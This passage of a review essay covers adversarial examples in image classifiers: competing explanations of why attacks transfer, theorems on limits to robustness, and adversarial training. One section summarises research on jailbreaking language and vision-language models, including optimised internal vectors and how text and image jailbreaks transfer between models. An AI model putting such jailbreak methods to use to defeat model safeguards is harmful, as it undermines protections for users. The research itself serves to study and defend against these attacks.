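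Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a gap in the random-label version. Random labels are initially unrelated to anything visible, so even a slight push towards "cat" makes cat-like shapes a little more common among the pictures labelled "cat". Goh attributed at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy to robust features introduced this way. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the fixed rule to prevent this. If a visible feature has the value 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, it still strongly indicates the original animal, and therefore the wrong label.

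Ilyas and colleagues also connected these features to transfer. They trained five architectures on a fixed-rule set of mislabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. They then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks with the same architectures. The architectures that learned more from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled more often. Five architectures is a small sample, but we would expect this result if transfer came from shared features.

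### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Not every adversarial example contains such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a target network on CIFAR-10, then ten more networks of the same design from new random starts. Each step of the attack altered the image to push the target towards a chosen wrong class and the other ten towards the correct class. This was meant to cancel whatever the networks had in common and leave only the target's own quirks. Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack, counting a success only if it gave the chosen wrong label.

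| Attack | Limit on the change | Fooled the target | Fooled the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Largest change 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | Largest change 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard | Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled training with these examples, using the 8/255 limit, the new network learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels. It classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the training examples came from the standard attack.

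Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile patterns. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a network has to change its answer abruptly between that picture and similar ones with correct labels.

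Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the "bugs" would not remove the ones that do. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer, that a new network learns nothing from them, and that including them in the comparison of five architectures gives a point close to the same trend line. This reply is convincing on the narrower question of transfer. Nakkiran's result is harder to reconcile with the linear account, because if all the networks were close to one linear classifier, it should be difficult to fool one almost every time while almost never fooling others just like it.

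### Does it matter how the network learned?

In all these experiments, the networks learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn without labels. They tried three such methods: contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two distorted copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it learns to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove added noise.

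The researchers used classifiers trained on labels to extract two sets of images, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, three without labels and one with. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. In the results of Ilyas and colleagues for learning with labels, the two kinds of feature had looked almost equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823 on CIFAR-10.

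Adversarial images transferred well between three architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks that had learned in different ways, even when both were ResNet-50s. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features of the images.

That conclusion depends on what counts as a real feature. Ilyas and colleagues only required a feature to predict the label, and a pattern can do that without helping to fill in a missing patch. But the result shows that training two networks on the same pictures isn't enough to give them the same weaknesses.

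Li and colleagues also rechecked a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had rebuilt the training images to contain mainly robust features and found that ordinary training on them gave a fairly robust classifier. In one test with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a stronger set of attacks left only 12.37% accuracy, so rebuilding the data this way doesn't remove the weakness either.

Shared training history also seems to matter outside standard laboratory datasets. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong association between transfer and shared pretraining, the general training a model receives before it learns its specific task. But shared architecture made more difference for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data made more difference for another. The study didn't measure the detectors' gradients or internal representations,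 so it can't show what the related detectors had in common.

### Features that overlap

A different explanation starts from how networks store features. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features can't all have perpendicular directions, so they interfere with one another.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store the evidence for four classes, A, B, C and D. It can give each class a direction in the plane: A east, B north, C west and D south. Evidence for a class moves a point in that class's direction, and the class's score is how far the point ends up in that direction. Evidence for C therefore lowers the score of A, and evidence for D lowers the score of B:

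score A = a − c, and score B = b − d,

where a, b, c and d are the amounts of evidence. (C and D have the same scores with the signs reversed.) If most inputs contain evidence for only one or two classes, this rarely causes trouble. But an attacker can choose an unusual combination. In the table, the attacker changes each amount by just 0.04.

| | a | b | c | d | Score A | Score B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
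| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
| Altered | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.38 | B |

There is still more evidence for A than for any other class, so A is still correct, but the network now outputs B. A layer with four dimensions could give each class a direction perpendicular to the others. The scores would then be 0.56 for A and 0.54 for B, and the attack would fail. Half of the attack's effect came from C and D, which should have no bearing on the choice between A and B.

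Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the general rule for a linear network. To make class k overtake class j as efficiently as possible, for a given Euclidean length, the attacker changes each input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores input i, and the w's are the directions in which it reads the classes. For the four classes above, this gives −1, +1, +1 and −1, which matches the attack in the table. With perpendicular directions it would give −1, +1, 0 and 0.

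The rule also predicts when an attack will transfer. If a second network has the same four arrows, all rotated by 30 degrees, the angles between them are the same, so the best attack is too. But if the second network puts A opposite D and B opposite C, the altered input scores 0.56 − 0.16 = 0.40 for A and 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30 for B, the same as before the attack.

Stevinson and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks that had to fit evidence for many classes into fewer dimensions. They compared the directions of actual and predicted attacks by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, against about zero for random directions. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks were linear, and an attack that follows the gradient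 in a linear network more or less has to go in the predicted direction, whatever the cause of the weakness.

In a better test, the researchers gave the networks as many dimensions as classes. They made 1,000 attempts at each strength of attack and found no adversarial examples. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that matching dimensions to classes also gives the network more capacity, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

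To study transfer, researchers trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starts, and varied which kinds of evidence tended to appear together. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, every training run arranged the arrows differently, and attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time. When the classes came in linked pairs, the rate was 33%. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed cycle, the networks all settled on nearly the same arrangement, and the rate was 98%. So networks that solve the same kind of task can share almost no weaknesses if nothing in the data forces them into the same arrangement.

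### From small networks to image classifiers

The evidence weakens as the networks become more realistic. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the angles between the ten classes to predict how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. When the layer had two dimensions, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89, but the classifier was 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so overlap between the classes in its last layer can't be the main reason they succeed, though features may overlap in earlier layers.

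Strong weight decay had a similar effect even without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Training from different random starts also produced similar angles between the classes, which must be true if the account is to explain transfer in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

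Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, which store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that these versions contain less superposition. But they had no way to change superposition in a real classifier and see whether its robustness changed.

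They also suggest an explanation for the mislabelled training sets, which is that an adversarial change contains interfering combinations of useful features that a new network can learn from. If so, the explanations based on non-robust features and on superposition are compatible.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts in the same kind of small network. Of its 100 input features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak, and the weak ones represented non-robust features. In all four settings tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. In two of those settings, ordinary training dropped none. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. Because the network was learning to reproduce its input, losing a weak feature added only about 1/900 as much squared error as losing a strong one. Real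 non-robust features may not be so easy to drop. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that studies of adversarial training in general have found different trends in the number of features, depending on how they count them.

### The same function with different insides

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representation usually can't. This would explain why adversarial images transfer between image classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, but two earlier studies found that images crafted to jailbreak one vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, did not work on others.

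The proof takes a few lines. Let a network turn the input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then compute its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x).

Two networks can give the same output for every input even if they represent inputs in different coordinates. If the first network represents an input x as φ(x) and has output weights w, the second can represent x as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and have output weights Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel when the output is computed, so any change to the input does the same harm to both networks.

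If a change δ is instead added to the internal representation, the first network's output moves by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are generally different. If Q is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and the typical size of the effect is a fraction √(2/πH) of the original. For a representation with H = 512 numbers, that is about 3.5%.

This doesn't conflict with the result of Stevinson and colleagues. A rotation keeps the angles between features, so an attack on the input still works, but an attack on the representation works only if the coordinates match.

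Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starts. Changes to the input images that fooled one network transferred well to the others. Changes to a network's internal layers hardly transferred, except occasionally at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. With language models, the researchers optimised 80 internal vectors placed before the user's request. These could jailbreak the model they were made for but mostly failed on other models, unless the two models' representations were closely aligned.

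Finally, Gupta and colleagues jailbroke vision-language models with added text. These attacks transferred to some models with up to 100% success, but to others not at all. To explain why image jailbreaks had earlier failed to transfer, they treat a picture as a change to the language model's internal representation, because a separate component converts the picture into that model's internal vectors. They found that image jailbreaks could transfer when these representations were similar enough. Their explanation is plausible, but most people would call a picture an input, and the theory would be easier to test if it stated in advance which inputs count as internal.

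The proof also assumes that the two networks agree on every possible input, including adversarial ones. Real networks trained on the same task agree on most ordinary images, but it is unclear why they would also agree on adversarial images. Nakkiran's examples show that they don't always agree on these.

### Robust models that fool one another

Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, so the rival accounts can be tested on adversarially trained networks. In their December 2025 study of 36 architectures, Awad and colleagues crafted attack images on both normally and adversarially trained surrogates. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight larger target models on these images and on unaltered ones.

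| Images | Adversarially trained targets | Normally trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Crafted on normally trained models | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Crafted on adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Adversarially trained models fail badly on adversarial images made against one another. Awad and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture influenced a model's decision. In a photograph of an ostrich, an ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version relied more on the head, body and legs. If robust models all use the same visible parts of an object, an attack that disrupts those parts will harm them all.

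This fits the features account well. A network trained to ignore non-robust features should be largely unaffected when an attacker reverses them, but a change to robust features should harm both kinds of model. Architecture still mattered. Images crafted on a small adversarially trained transformer reduced the accuracy of a larger one to 6.9%, and that of the adversarially trained convolutional networks to between 15% and 28%.

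The budget was 16/255, eight times the 2/255 that the models were trained against. Even at 5/255, a direct attack cut the same eight robust models to between 6% and 13% accuracy. The 13.16% was therefore measured far outside the range the models were trained for.

Such a large budget also makes the cause harder to identify. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes of 16/255 may damage the picture enough to lower any model's accuracy, even if the models have no weak directions in common. They recommend using 4/255 and counting only images that every model classified correctly beforehand. Under these stricter conditions, they still found transfer between robust classifiers. They also found that robust classifiers with different architectures were sensitive to similar regions of an image. Damage alone can't explain all the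 results of Awad and colleagues, because the budget was the same for both kinds of surrogate, yet the robust models kept 48% accuracy with one kind and 13% with the other.

### Telling the accounts apart

| Shared cause | What it predicts | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A common linear classifier | Digit classifiers choose the same wrong label | Changes that fool one network but not others of the same design |
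| Non-robust features in the data | Networks can learn from "mislabelled" images, and examples that don't transfer teach them nothing | Poor transfer between networks that learned from the same images in different ways |
| Similar overlap between features | Transfer rises as the angles between features become more alike | Attacks on image classifiers with a dimension for every class |
| Similar functions | Changes to inputs transfer better than changes to internal representations | Why networks agree on altered images |

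The non-robust features explanation has the best support for image classifiers, because Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data of real classifiers and got the result it predicts. The superposition explanation makes more exact predictions, but its main evidence on transfer comes from networks with seven classes and two dimensions. Similarity of functions describes transfer more than it explains it, since two models that an altered image fools in the same way are giving the same output for that image.

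To test the linear account directly, researchers could train a linear classifier on the same images, remove from each adversarial change the part that moves this classifier's scores, and try what remains on other networks. If the remainder fooled them as often as the full change did, a common linear classifier could not be the main reason that adversarial changes transfer.

Separating the effects of superposition from those of non-robust features is harder. Ideally, researchers would reduce the overlap between features in a real classifier while keeping its data, capacity and accuracy the same. If transfer then fell, overlap would be a cause in its own right. If it didn't, the data would be the more likely source. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists as an open question whether overlap can be reduced in this way and whether doing so would make a model more robust.

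A more practical test would use networks trained with and without labels, like those of Li and colleagues. If superposition explains transfer, the pairs of networks whose features have the most similar angles should also share the most adversarial examples, regardless of how each network was trained.

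## Can the weakness be removed?

None of these accounts shows whether a good classifier can be built without the weakness. If ordinary training is at fault, a better method might produce a robust classifier. But around 2018, several teams proved limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, no matter how it is trained. Other researchers have since argued that photographs don't meet the conditions of those theorems. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 47% to at least 74%, though ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% of the unaltered pictures right.

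### Almost every point is near the boundary

The theorems rely on a strange property of high-dimensional spaces. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues illustrates it with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Points in the northern half, where the first coordinate x₁ is positive, belong to class A, and those in the southern half to class B. A point's distance from the plane separating the classes is the size of x₁.

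Every point on the sphere satisfies x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² = 1. The coordinates all behave alike, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a value a with probability at most its average divided by a. So

P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na), and choosing a = 1/√n gives P(|x₁| ≥ 1/n^¼) ≤ 1/√n.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n = 150,528, so 1/n^¼ is about 0.05 and 1/√n is about 0.0026. At least 99.7% of the points therefore lie within about 0.05 of the boundary, although the poles are 1 away from it. On an ordinary globe, only 5% of the surface is that close to the plane of the equator.

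Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Markov's inequality is a crude tool, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a sharper bound. The share of the sphere that lies more than ε outside a given half is at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

With ε = 0.01 this is 0.034% on each side, so more than 99.9% of the points lie within 0.01 of the boundary. For an image of medium brightness, a change of 1% of its length is about 1.3 brightness steps per value. Redrawing the boundary doesn't help, because a hemisphere already has the fewest points near its boundary of any region that covers half the sphere.

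In this example, a point that crosses the equator does belong to the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer there is correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates results like this from those that require the model to be wrong about the altered input. Bastounis and colleagues describe a result of the second kind, by Gilmer and colleagues, in which the two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other. Moving along a sphere never changes the true class, but if a model misclassifies a small fixed share of one sphere, an average point on that sphere is only about 1/√n from a mistake.

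### Three theorems about every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues replaced the sphere with the cube of all possible images, in which each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumed that a smooth function g, called a generator, produces the images from d random numbers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small classification task in which accuracy and robustness conflict. None of the three papers restricted how the classifier works internally.

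| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | g stretches distances by at most a factor L; the d numbers follow independent bell curves; no class has more than half the images | At least 83% of images change class within a distance of 2L, while a typical image has a length of about √d |
| Shafahi and colleagues | No image in the class is more than U times as likely as it would be if all images were equally likely; the classifier gives the class at most half the cube | A share of at least 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the class is misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of another answer |
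| Tsipras and colleagues | One strong feature is right with probability p; many weak features each shift by η on average with the class; the attacker may move every feature by 2η | A classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) |

Suppose the task in the last row has 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has noise of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. If the attacker may shift every feature by 0.06, the average of 0.03 becomes −0.03, and the sign is wrong 99.9% of the time.

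The strong feature is 1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't reverse it, so a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without an attack. To do better on ordinary inputs, a classifier has to rely on the weak features. By the theorem, a classifier with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 76% accuracy under attack, and one with 99% can have at most 19%. More training data won't remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

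Fawzi and colleagues also proved that if two classifiers disagree on 5% of the generated images, and no class has more than 45% of the images, then at least 73% of the images have a change of length 2L or less that alters both classifiers' answers. This is another possible reason for transfer, and it applies even when the models have different architectures.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

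Fawzi and colleagues tested their bound by fitting a generator with d = 100 to CIFAR-10. They calculated that, for a quarter of the images, some change of at most 10% of the image's length must be able to change any classifier's answer. In practice, for the most fragile quarter of images, changes of at most 0.02% were enough to fool an ordinary network, and changes of at most 0.2% were enough to fool an adversarially trained one. The bound therefore leaves room for the adversarially trained network to become 50 times more robust.

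The bound on the cube is severe for images of pure random noise, where U = 1. At least 99.97% of them lie within a distance of 1 of an image that gets a different answer. At 224 by 224 pixels, that is less than one brightness step per value. But U becomes enormous as soon as the images have any structure. If each value stays within half the brightness range and is otherwise random, U is 2 to the power 150,528. The theorem then guarantees nothing until the change reaches a length of about 129, or 85 steps on every value, which anyone could see.

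Shafahi and colleagues make a similar point by enlarging MNIST digits. Replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels gives an image more dimensions, but the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the size of the picture. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They suspect that the variety of the images matters more than the number of pixels. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

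In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart classes are in real datasets. For every training image, they used the largest-change norm to find the nearest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest such distance in each dataset, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
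|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, the researchers left out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. In every case the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker who starts from one image can't get even halfway to an image of another class. If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a simple classifier that chooses the class containing the nearest image is always right and withstands any change smaller than r. In the task invented by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is large compared with the gap between their averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't built into image classification.

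I find this a convincing answer to the claim of inevitability, but it doesn't provide a way to build the classifier. The rule needs a list of every image that could belong to each class. With only a training set, "choose the nearest image" becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which can be wrong about new pictures. Yang and colleagues also measured only existing photographs. A changed photograph may be far from every real picture of another class and still be hard to recognise.

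Other researchers have estimated directly how much of the problem concentration could cause. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that it is "not the sole reason" existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimated that concentration alone would still allow a robust accuracy above 93.7% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, though a classifier that good may not be learnable.

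### Back to the sphere

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a tiny part of the space, whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. This isn't enough, because two classes could crowd into the same small region. A robust classifier does exist if each class has its own region and the regions still barely overlap after being expanded by twice the largest change the attacker can make.

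Their example uses the same sphere as before, but class A now lies within a distance of 0.1 of one chosen point P, and is dense near P. Class B is spread evenly over the rest. If P is taken as the pole, nearly all of class B is close to the equator, about 1.57 from P along the surface. A boundary at a distance of 0.8 from P therefore leaves a margin of about 0.7 on both sides for almost every point. The danger has gone even though the number of dimensions hasn't changed. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues remains true, but it doesn't apply here because class A is so dense near P that no finite U exists.

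Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but don't give a general way to find one. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) show that for certain classification tasks, a network of any fixed size can fit all the training and test data perfectly, yet a single tiny change to at most two input values makes it fail on many of those same inputs. A network of a different size exists that is both accurate and stable on them, but the number of neurons has to grow with the data, so no training method that fixes the architecture in advance, including adversarial training, can find it. The researchers leave open whether the problem can be solved, but conclude that solving it will take a change of method.

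The numbers in this theorem are far from those used in practice. It applies once the number of examples exceeds a constant times P^(3/2), where P is the product of the layer sizes after adding one to each. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10^45 examples, leaving out the constant. The better network is also only modestly stable, since the change it is sure to withstand shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples. The researchers constructed the tasks, and the proof does not show that recognising road signs is one of them.

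### What robustness may cost

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network withstood attack on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on, but on only 43.5% of new ones. The network had enough capacity to be robust, so its weakness on new images was a failure to generalize.

A shortage of data would explain this. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions. They chose the spread of the clouds so that a single training example is enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy. To withstand changes of up to ε in every coordinate, a learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples, and no method can manage with fewer than that divided by log d. For a fixed ε, the requirement grows like √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388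 for a 224 by 224 one. (Unknown constants make these a guide to the trend and no more.)

How much extra data is needed depends on the images. In the second model, each value is either −1 or 1, and a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of the two needs hardly any extra data. MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are almost black or white. Rounding removes a change of 0.1 before classification, which helps explain why researchers made quick progress on MNIST and slow progress on photographs.

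Robustness may also require much larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p adjustable numbers that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. With high probability, its sensitivity (the largest factor by which it can stretch a change) is at least of order

√(nd/p).

Fitting n training examples, each described by d numbers, takes a model with roughly n adjustable numbers. Fitting them smoothly, with a sensitivity that doesn't grow with n or d, takes about nd, because a smooth function has little chance of matching random labels at many scattered points. A family of models must therefore contain a great many functions before one of them is likely to fit.

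Bubeck and Sellke compare this with experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 adjustable numbers and reached 95% at about 3 million. Their law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million, if the digits really vary in only 15 to 150 independent directions. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

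The law also depends on an assumption close to the concentration property of the sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and finds that about n adjustable numbers may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one bound for general data of limited range requires sensitivity to be at least of order n to the power 1/d. With ImageNet's 14 million images and an estimated 40 independent directions, this is about 1.5, which is hardly a restriction. The law also gives only a minimum size, and ordinary training can still produce a fragile network well above it.

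### Are people an exception?

People recognise altered photographs easily, and Pal and colleagues treat human vision as an example of a robust classifier. If it is one, no theorem that covers every classifier can rule out robustness on natural images. Fawzi and colleagues argue that either natural images don't come from a smooth generator with a great many dimensions, or small changes exist that fool people too.

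Some changes do fool people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) review several experiments in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Elsayed and colleagues found that images crafted to fool ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found that small changes to ImageNet photographs can mislead people more easily if they are crafted to fool a network trained to be robust. More time to look may not help people with these images. Guo and colleagues found that nerve cells in the primate visual system are also susceptible.

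These effects are weak compared with what the same methods do to a network, but the comparison is unequal because an attacker can calculate a network's slopes exactly and nobody can do that with a person. Researchers have therefore tested human vision mainly with images made to fool other systems, which amounts to a transfer attack. Human vision is good evidence that much more robust recognition is possible, but it doesn't prove that a recogniser could withstand an attacker who knows everything about it, or that gradient descent could find one.

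### Training against an attacker

The most successful practical defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over changes δ within ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where x is an image and y its correct label. The two goals pull against each other, so the procedure alternates between them. For each batch of images, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and takes several steps, often ten, towards the most harmful change it can find. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of ten attack steps at about nine times that of ordinary training. Awad and colleagues used a cheaper version called free adversarial training,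 which goes over each batch several times and uses a single gradient calculation to update both the weights and the images.

The search doesn't always find the true maximum, so this method comes with no guarantee. Early versions used a single step along the gradient, and attacks with several steps defeated the resulting networks.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the errors under attack into images that the classifier gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right but that lie too close to a boundary. Its method, TRADES, has a setting that lets the developer put more weight on one kind of error or the other. The next table shows results from Yang and colleagues, using the same budgets as before and a ten-step attack. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which often helps a network cope with new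 data.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 90.33% | 82.25% |

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, 16.5 percentage points of the error under attack are mistakes it makes even without an attack, and 40 points come from images it normally classifies correctly but that lie too close to a decision boundary. The result on Restricted ImageNet is better partly because the attack could change each pixel by little more than one brightness step.

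The loss of ordinary accuracy matters in practice because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a self-driving car meets far more ordinary signs than attacked ones. Its designers may therefore prefer a more accurate classifier even if it is easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that the more accurate of 18 ImageNet models tended to be less robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss of accuracy from its own method and still describes this as a common trade-off.

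### How far has robust accuracy come?

In 2018, the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, reported by Schmidt and colleagues. The best figure was about 71% by 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. The last two figures are for a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become the standard test. *Auto-ART* (April 2026) still described a 2023 model with 70.69% as the state of the art. That suggests slow progress, but the paper omits the 74% model and may omit better ones too.

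The 74% model learned from 300 million artificial pictures made by image generators, which fits the finding that robustness needs more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10 to the power 30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. Their best model used a little over 10 to the power 21. The details of the forecast deserve little trust, because it extends to about a billion times more computation than that model used and assumes the training methods of 2024. Still, it suggests that scaling up the same method is a poor plan.

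The researchers also showed people the images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that people would get about 90% of the attacked test images right, because the attack had changed the other 10% so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but if it is right, a perfect score on this test is neither possible nor desirable, and the remaining gap is between 74% and about 90%. It would also mean that the usual assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows is false for small, blurry photographs.

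For ImageNet, the published figures are harder to compare because the attacks were allowed changes of different sizes. The large adversarially trained models of Awad and colleagues kept at most 13% accuracy under a direct attack of 5/255, but they had been trained with the method that needs less computation and against smaller changes, so they are not the best that researchers can do. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) used an adversarially trained transformer that classified 731 of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. That is fairly close to the 78.3% that the ordinary models of Awad and colleagues averaged, but it doesn't show how many of the photographs the transformer would still classify correctly under a strong attack.

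### Defences that failed

Adversarial training stands out partly because so many alternatives failed. Shafahi and colleagues list more than a dozen defences that other researchers had broken by 2018. Some compressed the image or rebuilt it from patches of other images before classifying it. Others added randomness, used a second network to clean the image, or tried to detect altered images and reject them. In a single paper, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated a group of defences presented at one leading conference that year.

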